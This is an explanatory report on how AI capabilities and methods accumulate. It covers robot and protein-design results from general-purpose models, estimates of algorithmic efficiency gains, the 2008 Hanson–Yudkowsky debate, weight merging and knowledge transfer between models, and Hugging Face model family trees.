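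The American company Physical Intelligence makes π0 and π0.7. Both models add a smaller network, called an action expert, to a language backbone. The action expert generates the robot's movements, so the backbone no longer has to express them as words. It has 300 million weights in π0 and 860 million in π0.7, which appeared in April 2026. Each demonstration in π0.7's training data is labelled with details such as its speed and quality, so the company can train on slow or failed attempts without teaching the robot to imitate them.

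One π0.7 model folded laundry, made espresso and built boxes as well as earlier models that the company had tuned for each job. It also folded T-shirts in 80% of attempts on an industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempts with that robot.

How far π0.7 can go beyond its training is less certain. The company presents loading a sweet potato into an air fryer as a new combination of known skills. The model failed without help and succeeded when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. But its training data included two episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer. The data also included recordings from another laboratory, and The Decoder found that one shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence concedes that the data are too large and varied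 to establish which tasks are really new.

Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers upload their own robot data and fine-tune its latest models on its computers, according to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers can therefore adapt a model without having the original training data or the computing equipment needed for fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind builds its robot models on its general-purpose Gemini models. The first Gemini Robotics started from Gemini 2.0, the company's head of robotics, Parada, said in 2025. By July 2026, a compact version could adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

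Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that in a pilot on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays with 96% success. The robot's manufacturer, Apptronik, said that a few weeks of additional training had greatly improved the models and that performance dropped very little in the factory. In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, success rates were 30% to 100% higher than with earlier versions, depending on the task.

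DeepMind used a second general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, to turn camera recordings of real scenes into thousands of simulations for development. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that the model controlling the robots runs on remote servers, which delays its commands, and that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% of failures in repetitive work to be hard to remove.

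### Does a better language model make a better robot?

If a robot model gets most of its ability from its backbone, progress in language models should carry over to robots almost automatically. *VLM4VLA* (2026) points out that most earlier research focused on elaborate networks for producing movements and neglected the backbone's effect. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) swapped backbones within one robot system and found that more capable vision-language models generally gave better control. Enlarging the part that produces movements also improved performance significantly, so the backbone was not the only limit.

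General-purpose language models can now control robots without a neural network dedicated to movement. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Laurente-Ticong describes the test in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while separate software kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs on each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save notes for later. The evaluation then used different room layouts and lighting.

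OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With partial credit it scored 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse around packages, and Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano. Grasping was much harder. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. Whenever they succeeded in moving a box onto a shelf, they did it by pressing the box between the robot's palms.

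The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a similar mix of strengths. Users discovered its skill with robots soon after its release in September 2026, and it briefly led RoboDojo, a test of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra did very well on tasks that call for general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and badly on precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite pattern, so a few more precision tasks might have put another model first.

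These results suggest that a better language model improves a robot's understanding of instructions and situations more than its dexterity. Speed is another obstacle, as Astra paused for seconds before each movement. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that researchers disagree about what will follow. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that such models will take over, because they react slowly to sudden changes and are too large to run on board a robot.

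Some of the delay comes from the software around the model. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra controlled real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically needed 16.6 minutes. After researchers gave it tools to adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, typically in 4 minutes. The average cost of running the model fell from $164 to $13 per attempt. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the size of the improvement indicates that the software around a reused model can greatly affect its performance.

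### Protein design with a general-purpose model

A protein is a chain of chemical units, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence. It largely determines the shape, which affects what the protein does. Biologists have recorded billions of sequences, and a network can pretrain on them much as a language model pretrains on text.

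Several biology systems use such a network as a backbone. In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a protein language model, a protein shape predictor and a map of 6.8 billion proteins, as Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reports. Its makers trained the shape predictor, ESMFold2, on top of the 6-billion-weight language model, which stayed frozen, according to Hugging Face's *ESMC 6B*. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* connects two existing models, combining features from the protein model ESM3 with the language model Qwen3 to predict what a protein does and explain the prediction in words. The language model can draw on ESM3's pretraining across millions of sequences instead of learning protein biology from scratch.

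In 2025 OpenAI trained a separate model for proteins, GPT-4b micro, described in its *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*. In November 2026 the company showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could do much of this work using only reasoning and code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, a researcher can switch between tasks by rewriting the prompt, whereas specialised models accept only certain kinds of input and may need new software or further training to handle others.

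In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and the place on each where a new small protein, known as a minibinder, should attach. It wrote code that generated shapes for the minibinders. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed sequences for the shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. In other experiments, GPT-6.2 wrote sequences itself or redesigned parts of existing antibodies. The table gives the results reported in Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

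| What GPT-6.2 designed | Candidates tested | Candidates that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of minibinders for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New sequences for known minibinders, target MDM2 | 88 | 75 (85%) |
| New sequences for known minibinders, target VEGF-A | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| New sequences for known minibinders, target PD-1 | 59 | 8 (14%) |
| Sequences for three new shapes | 107 | 14 (13%) |
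| Three binding loops in each of six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

Success rates were generally higher when the design started from a protein that already bound its target. Of the 35 successful minibinders in the main experiment, 18 bound the target IL-17A and only one bound TrkA.

The 11% rate measures the whole process, including the specialised models that supplied sequences and filtered the candidates, so it does not show how good GPT-6.2's shapes were on their own. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes, reported higher success rates, but stricter filtering or a looser definition of binding can raise the rate. A fair comparison would put shapes from both models through the same later steps.

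Computer tests provide a more direct comparison of the models, though they are based on predicted shapes rather than real proteins. On 30 problems in which a design must include a specified structural feature, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, the model used in the laboratory experiments, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The general models were clearly weaker at predicting a protein's complete shape from its sequence, which is what ESMFold2 does.

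Researchers also disagree about how much protein biology the models understand. Some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI's evidence against this includes two sequences that GPT-6.2 wrote for the same new shape. They differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. UA.News also reports that Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, tested models on little-known bacterial proteins. Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted the proteins' sequences better than specialised protein language models did. Little-known proteins are less likely to appear in textbooks and papers, although their sequences may still be in public databases that the models trained on.

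For now, a general-purpose model mainly saves researchers from having to learn and coordinate many separate tools. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says that key stages still need specialised systems. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI* that Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised systems to stay ahead of general-purpose models on most individual tasks. A protein may bind its target without changing the target's activity, so laboratories would still have to test its effects, stability and selectivity before using it in a drug.

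## Do algorithms accumulate as trained models do?

Most of today's language, robot and protein models use the same network design, the Transformer, even when they share no weights. Algorithms are therefore reused across projects much as trained models are, but it is harder to tell how much each new algorithm adds to earlier ones.

Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, raised a broader version of this question in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He distinguished intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that perform them. If each function needs its own algorithm, AI will advance through a great many specialised insights. A few broadly applicable methods might instead bring rapid progress on an extremely wide range of tasks.

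Karnofsky thought the evidence was compatible with both. He thought most earlier progress looked specialised, but deep learning (neural networks with many layers) had recently improved image recognition, speech recognition and game playing. One system had reached human-like scores on many Atari games without separate tuning for each. He saw a real possibility that one to three more advances as general as deep learning would let AI outperform people in many fields.

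### The Transformer in four fields

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network designed for translation. Earlier translation networks typically read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. The Transformer instead compares each token in a sentence with all the others to calculate how much to draw on each, then adds up their information in those proportions. In "the heron returned to its nest", for example, "its" might draw heavily on "heron". Older designs already included this operation, called attention, as an addition. Vaswani and colleagues kept it and removed most of the rest. Processors can make the comparisons in parallel, so training is faster. The Transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than 2 points on a standard scale, and set a single-model record in English-to-French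 after 3.5 days of training on eight graphics processors.

Attention needs only a list of tokens and a record of their order, so researchers who want to use it in another field mainly have to decide what a token should be.

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into square patches and treated every patch as a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. The resulting Transformer compared well with the best convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters across a picture. It also took much less computing to train, but it needed pretraining on a very large collection of pictures, partly because a Transformer has to learn from data that neighbouring pixels belong together, an assumption built into convolutional networks.

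Proteins needed less adjustment, because a protein is already a sequence. Each amino acid becomes a token, so the vocabulary has about 20 main entries instead of tens of thousands. Protein models such as the ESM family learn by filling in hidden amino acids, much as Google's BERT learned by filling in hidden words.

For robots, the output had to change too. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) used a Transformer to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each action consists of seven numbers for the movement of the robot's hand and one for ending the attempt, as *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) explains. The Transformer produces each number as a token, as RT-2 later did. A review, *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023), describes RT-1 as essentially a combination of existing architectures. Much of the new work was recording about 130,000 attempts at more than 700 tasks.

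The Transformer's spread supports Karnofsky's second possibility. But each field still needed its own data, and we can't infer from one successful method how many others stayed in the field where they began. The Transformer also isn't better at every size. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature image Transformer did badly when given only as much computing as a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits.

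### AlphaGo's combination of search and networks

Algorithms can also accumulate when developers combine them. Before AlphaGo, the best programs for the board game Go used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game and spends more time on moves that have led to good results so far. Google DeepMind combined this search with convolutional networks, which can process the board as an image. A policy network picked out moves worth exploring, and a value network estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games from an online server and then on games the program played against itself. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five formal games.

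The president of the British Go Association called this a "large, sudden jump in strength". In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (March 2016), Brundage argued that the jump was smaller than it looked, because AlphaGo also had far more hardware and staff than its rivals. Its largest version used 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary ones. He found no other Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, and the only one he knew to use graphics processors, Facebook's darkfmcts3, had 64 of them. Changes in hardware alone moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. With a single graphics processor, it would have been only slightly better than the leading programs Crazy Stone and Zen. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two.

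Go programs other than AlphaGo were already improving through neural networks. Darkfmcts3, for example, had risen two or three ranks in a few months. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from the trend in computer Go to predict superhuman play within four years, which Brundage considered only one year off. Progress then slowed, but sped up again shortly before AlphaGo's victory. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported results, but might have been in line with a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

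Nobody had calculated such an adjusted trend, and Brundage could not compare AlphaGo with its rivals on equal hardware. He also noted that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without tree search, which suggests that its networks alone were a substantial advance. His argument therefore weakens the case for a sudden algorithmic leap but does not rule one out. AlphaGo later beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, in four of five games.

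### Same accuracy, less computing

To separate better algorithms from bigger computers, researchers fix a level of performance and measure how much computing later methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the network with which Krizhevsky and colleagues beat hand-designed features on ImageNet in 2012. AlexNet took 90 passes through the training pictures. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes to reach the same accuracy, and each pass needed about half as much computing. If one AlexNet pass costs 1 unit, the totals are:

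- AlexNet: 90 passes × 1 unit = 90 units
- EfficientNet-b0: 4 passes × 0.5 units = 2 units

The newer network needs 44 times less computing. Hernandez and Brown express this as a halving of the computing needed every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

Successive record holders needed 4, 11, 21, 25 and finally 44 times less computing than AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown credit a combination of ideas, including the shortcut connections that He and colleagues introduced with ResNet. This is fairly direct evidence that algorithms build on one another, though the exact factor depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the total gain from 44 times to 30. The pace also differed between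 tasks. In translation, the Transformer matched a network from three years earlier with 61 times less computing.

The estimate also depends on the accuracy target. Old networks can reach an easy target with somewhat more computing but might need almost unlimited amounts to reach a hard one, so a hard target makes newer algorithms look far better. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy on ImageNet and every 0.7 months for 88%. For their main result, they fitted a formula to published networks that relates accuracy to computing, training pictures and year. It gave a halving every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

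Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, their scaling law is:

error = *A* / (*N* × *g*^*t*)^α + *B* / (*D* × *h*^*t*)^β

- *N* is the number of weights and *D* the amount of training text
- *t* is the number of years since a reference date
- *g* and *h* are the yearly improvements in how much a model gets out of each weight and each piece of text
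- *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants

If *g* is 1.5, for example, a model behaves like one from the year before with 50% more weights. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the compute needed to reach a given error falls by a factor of *g* × *h* each year. Ho and colleagues estimated that it halves every 8.4 months, with an uncertainty interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which makes *g* × *h* about 2.7.

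Ho and colleagues calculated that algorithms improved efficiency about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they call this a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. Their formula also does not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Over the same period, the computing that developers used grew about a million-fold, and they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to that growth.

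### Which algorithms made the difference?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern components from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same error. Most components saved less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, saved a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings predicted 21.7. Algorithmic gains therefore accumulate, but they overlap. Even with published estimates for changes the team did not test, the total saving at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

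Their explanation is that some algorithms save more computing as training runs grow. Before the Transformer, language models commonly used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than an LSTM to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grows because its error falls faster as computing increases.

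Another change with this property concerns how developers divide computing between larger models and more training text. Influential advice from 2020 was to use most additional computing for larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. The two recommendations give similar results for small training runs but diverge for large ones.

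Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the estimated savings are:

| Change | Reduction in computing |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times |
| From the 2020 advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 times |

Together these give a total gain of about 3,360. Measured in doublings, the first two rows make up 88% of that gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a total of 6,930 from an earlier version of the study.

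If this is right, developers with small budgets have gained much less from algorithms than the headline rates suggest. For a training run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20 times from algorithms, compared with 32 times from a decade of better hardware.

The measured rate also depends on which models researchers use for comparison. Suppose developers keep training the same improved kind of Transformer with ever larger budgets. Its efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything new, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. Much of the apparently steady progress from new algorithms may therefore come from the growing advantage of an old one.

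The extrapolation is the weak point because it starts from small experiments. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and the LSTM tests used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing power at which the results matter most. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better training settings might narrow the gap between the two, since researchers have spent years tuning Transformers and little time on large LSTMs.

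### Replies and new estimates in 2026

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, replied in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He thinks scale-dependent algorithms explain part of the measured gain, but he objects to the long extrapolation and attributes much of the gain to better data. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with algorithms that need scale. He also accepts a serious criticism of his own formula by Parker Whitfill. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess is still faster than before, at about 10 times a year with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It includes better data and post-training, the further training that gives models skills such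 as extended reasoning.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that most of the progress came from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with experiments. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published training recipe and one public text collection, then trained small models on combinations of them. At their largest budget, the newest text saved a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe 3.7. Using both saved a factor of about 15, well below the 44 expected from multiplying the separate savings, so these improvements also overlap.

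Their models were small and the test questions were fairly easy. Small models may benefit more from carefully selected text because they have less capacity to spare for bad examples. Patel and Han also argue that saving computing was not the main contribution of newer designs. Many of them stopped large training runs from failing or running out of memory, a benefit that comparisons of small models cannot measure.

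The table converts the estimates to a common unit, the factor by which the computing for fixed performance falls each year.

| Study | Scope | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image networks, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image networks | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models at the largest scales, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 11 months |
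| Patel and Han | Small language models and their data, 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 18 months |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for recent language models, with data and post-training | 10 | 3.6 months |

These studies measure different things, so similar figures do not necessarily confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this point about three well-known estimates near a factor of 3 or 4. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the rate for running costs at 3.2, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 4 to 8 for training, using Meta's Llama models as baselines, but had too little data to test whether the rate changes with scale.

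The effect of scale has probably changed how these numbers are interpreted more than it has changed the numbers themselves. Nearly all of them still show substantial yearly improvement. But if that improvement depends on growing budgets, measured algorithmic progress would also slow when budgets stopped growing.

### How methods travel, and what secrecy changes

Reusing an algorithm takes more work than copying a file of weights, because someone has to understand the method and implement it. Published papers describe the main idea, and shared code supplies details, such as training settings, that can determine whether the method works. Hernandez and Brown could compare a dozen or so image model designs with little tuning because PyTorch offered working versions of most of them. Patel and Han similarly relied on open recipes. Each recipe combined many small changes that were already publicly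 known, so a new project could start from all of them at once.

People also take methods with them from one project or employer to the next. Brundage points out that two of AlphaGo's developers, David Silver and Aja Huang, already had substantial experience with Go programs, which guided the choice of algorithms. Aidan Gomez, one of the Transformer paper's eight authors, later co-founded the language-model company Cohere, and Tom Brown left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. These moves can spread unpublished knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed, but the amount is difficult to measure.

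Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret. When Ho and colleagues discussed GPT-4's design in 2024, they could report only a rumour that it was a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. Competitors may have to rediscover a secret method, and outside researchers cannot include it in their measurements. Distillation only partly overcomes this secrecy, because it does not reveal how the teacher model's makers produced its abilities.

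*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much such private advantages matter. It compares the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and uses a statistical model to separate the effects of training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Methods therefore continued to spread despite the secrecy, or several companies found them independently.

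Efficiency also varied widely between developers. Microsoft, the most efficient, needed about one-sixtieth as much computing as small developers to reach the same score. But these advantages had little to do with the highest scores. Computing explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, where the best model's training budget grew nearly 5,000-fold. Among cheaper models that reached a fixed, modest score, shared progress and company advantages mattered about equally.

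A company's advantage can come from better data, skilled engineers or a larger model to use as a teacher, not only from secrets. Microsoft, for example, published papers on how it trained small models on textbook-like text. Mertens and colleagues found that two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, although their makers presumably had access to the same secrets.

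## Do new models build on old ones or start over?

Rival companies can adopt the same published method and still train every model from scratch. In 2008, before pretrained networks were common, people already disagreed about whether developers would also share what their systems had learned.

### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a series of blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how AI would come to exceed human abilities. Yudkowsky thought a single system might improve its own design, use its new ability to improve the design further, and far surpass everyone else within weeks or even hours. Hanson also expected growth to speed up, but across a whole economy of AI systems, companies and people trading with each other.

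Sharing mattered to both Hanson and Yudkowsky because it determines who benefits from an improvement. If one system can easily use what another has learned, the leader's gains soon reach its rivals; otherwise, an early lead can grow. Hanson listed leaks of information and shared standards among the factors that narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Yudkowsky accepted the list but disagreed with Hanson about how much sharing there would be.

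Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody writing an AI program in 2008 could buy a database of learned content and plug it in. Collections of examples existed, such as stored chess games, but each program had to do its own learning from them. He thought one obstacle was the great variety of designs. Another was that even two systems running the same code would each form their own concept of an apple, so their thoughts would in effect be "written in a different language". He thought cheaper computing would not help, because it would make it easier to share the raw data and repeat the learning instead. For similar reasons, he expected improvements to a system's code to stay within that system, apart from a few general algorithms.

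Yudkowsky allowed an exception for systems that the same programmers had built to the same design, which he said might be able to pass on learned content with a fair amount of work.

Hanson replied in a post called "Shared AI Wins" that a young technology normally comes in many designs. Some early cars, for example, ran on steam. Designs then converge, and people who keep to unusual standards lose out. He thought AI researchers neglected compatibility because they cared more about writing papers than building real systems, and that commercial developers would share more. He also thought an AI would need so much content that someone working alone from scratch couldn't supply it.

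Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s. The team used its own tools to make better ones and was years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

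### Which of them was right?

Hanson was right that designs would converge. Neural networks have replaced most of the approaches researchers were trying in 2008, and most of the leading networks are now Transformers. Anyone can also reuse learned content by downloading an ImageNet network or Google's BERT and using its features in a new application.

LLaVA is stronger evidence for Hanson than either of these. Copying ResNet-50 and fine-tuning it falls under Yudkowsky's exception, because both networks have the same design and the copy starts with the original's weights. LLaVA's image network and language model came from different organisations and had different designs, yet a small connecting layer was enough for them to work together.

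Hanson was right that AI would need a great deal of human knowledge, but wrong about where it would come from. He admired Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, and dismissed the idea that raw data and the right design could produce human-level intelligence as "pure fantasy." Language models learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text and made no use of Cyc.

The best evidence for Yudkowsky's view comes from the most capable language models. Companies usually train each new generation from random weights, even though the previous generation's weights were very expensive to produce. That is surprising if learned content is easy to pass on.

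Developers also can't simply pool what two trained language models have learned. If only one model's training text mentions a fact, no standard procedure copies that fact from its weights into the other's. A developer can have the first model write about the fact and train the second on that text, as in distillation, but this comes close to Yudkowsky's prediction that people would share data and repeat the learning.

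Developers rarely join language models, perhaps because they would gain little. The leading models have trained on much the same text, whereas an image network adds an ability that a language model lacks. Researchers could test this explanation by trying to join a model trained only on English and another trained only on Japanese into a translator, using less than 1% of the computing that went into the originals. If that worked, lack of demand would explain why such joins are rare. If it took far more computing, Yudkowsky's barrier would be real, at least between language models.

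So Hanson's view fits how people build applications, while Yudkowsky's fits how companies replace their largest models. The latter matters more for their original disagreement, which was about whether one project could pull far ahead. But the leading companies keep their weights secret for commercial reasons, so the lack of sharing between them is only weak evidence of a technical barrier.

### Averaging the weights of related models

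Developers can combine some networks without further training. Suppose the nature reserve's staff fine-tune ResNet-50 five times with different settings. They could keep only the best version, or they could average the five values of each weight to make a single network, called a model soup. The soup is often more accurate than the best of the five, and it takes no more computation to run than one of them.

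A related method, task arithmetic, works with the changes that fine-tuning makes. Subtracting the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones leaves a list of changes, called a task vector, and a developer can add several of these to the original model:

new weights = pretrained weights + λ × (changes from task A + changes from task B)

The number λ scales the changes. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the pretrained network, 0.56 after fine-tuning on birds and 0.47 after fine-tuning on insects. The changes are +0.06 and −0.03, so with λ = 1 the weight in the combined network is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. Subtracting a task vector can weaken an unwanted behaviour.

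Both methods need models with a common starting point, because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. For example, suppose a tiny network has two positive inputs, *x* and *y*. Its first unit passes on *x*, its second passes on *y*, and its output is 3 times the first unit minus the second, or 3*x* − *y*. If the two units are swapped along with their weights, the network still computes 3*x* − *y*, but its first unit now passes on *y* and its second passes on *x*.

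If a developer averages these two networks, both units compute (*x* + *y*)/2 and both output weights become (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The averaged network outputs *x* + *y*, which differs from the identical answers the two original networks give. Ten units in a layer can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so two networks trained from different random weights will hardly ever have their units in the same order by chance. They may also have learned somewhat different features, which reordering the units would not fix.

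Fine-tuned copies of one model largely avoid the problem, because each unit starts with the same function in every copy and fine-tuning usually changes it only a little. Networks that share their initial random weights and the early part of their training can often be averaged too. Two language models from different companies normally share neither, and if their layers differ in size, their weights don't match one to one. Weight averaging therefore helps developers who work on the same base model, such as hobbyists who merge versions of an image generator, but it falls well within Yudkowsky's exception.

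### Passing knowledge between unrelated models

Methods that work on unrelated models need additional training or exchange something less permanent than weights. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* looks for "complementary" knowledge, meaning things that one pretrained model gets right and another gets wrong. Even a weaker model can have some. Standard distillation transferred it poorly because the student tends to lose some of its own abilities while imitating the teacher. Transfer worked between nearly all pairs of models when the student imitated the teacher on some of the training examples and kept its own earlier answers on the rest.

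This weakens the claim that separately trained models cannot learn from each other. Each transfer still requires a training run, which is much more work than copying a file.

Language models can also exchange intermediate numbers while they run. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, a program pauses one model partway through its layers, combines its numbers with another model's, and lets it continue. On coordination games and reasoning tests, this improved results by up to 27.0% over exchanging written messages and used less than a quarter of the computation. The method needed no additional weights or training data.

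The 27.0% is the best case, and the exchange helps only with the current problem because the receiving model's weights do not change. Even carefully translated numbers from another model can be unusable. If they point in nearly the right direction but are far too large or small, the later layers will not process them properly.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest public record of who builds on whose models comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish trained models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models there. When developers upload a model, they can name the model it came from, and Laufer and colleagues used these labels to draw family trees. They distinguish four kinds of descendant:

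- a fine-tuned model
- a quantised model, with the same weights stored less precisely so that they take up less memory
- an adapter, a small set of added weights such as those from low-rank adaptation
- a merge, which combines the weights of two or more models

One tree starts with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model with 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 models made directly from the original, 13 are quantised copies and five are fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own. Both are fine-tuned, and most of the later models descend from one of them. Other trees are much larger. Some consist mainly of a popular model and its many direct descendants, while others continue for many generations.

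These trees show that developers do build on each other's derivatives, as Hanson would have expected. The trees are weaker evidence that improvements accumulate. A quantised copy needs less memory to run but is no more capable, so a chain of five generations may contain only one or two real changes. Laufer and colleagues also relied on what uploaders chose to record, so missing labels would make families look smaller than they are.

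The researchers measured family resemblance by comparing the models' descriptions, including their tasks, languages and licences. As expected, members of one family were more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would not produce this pattern, so developers who adapt the same model seem to make similar changes, such as dropping support for languages other than English.

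Licences also tended to become more permissive from parent model to descendant, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms. None of this measures the models' weights or what they can do, so it is better evidence of developers' habits than of inherited abilities.

The ten largest model families grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. A likely reason is that developers move to a newer base model when one appears and have to repeat much of the work done on the old one. If so, open-weight developers build on a base model for a while, then start over when somebody pretrains a better one.

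### Dependence on a few base models

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied which of these models people download. Their records cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They count at most one download per user per day. They exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching some old models that hardly anyone uses.

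The table shows where the downloaded models came from, in per cent. Each model counts towards whoever uploaded it, even if somebody else trained the original.

| Origin of the model | All downloads since 2020 | Models released August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without an affiliation | 38.7 | 33.8 |
| International and online groups | 11.3 | 23.8 |
| United States | 27.5 | 15.8 |
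| China | 6.3 | 17.1 |

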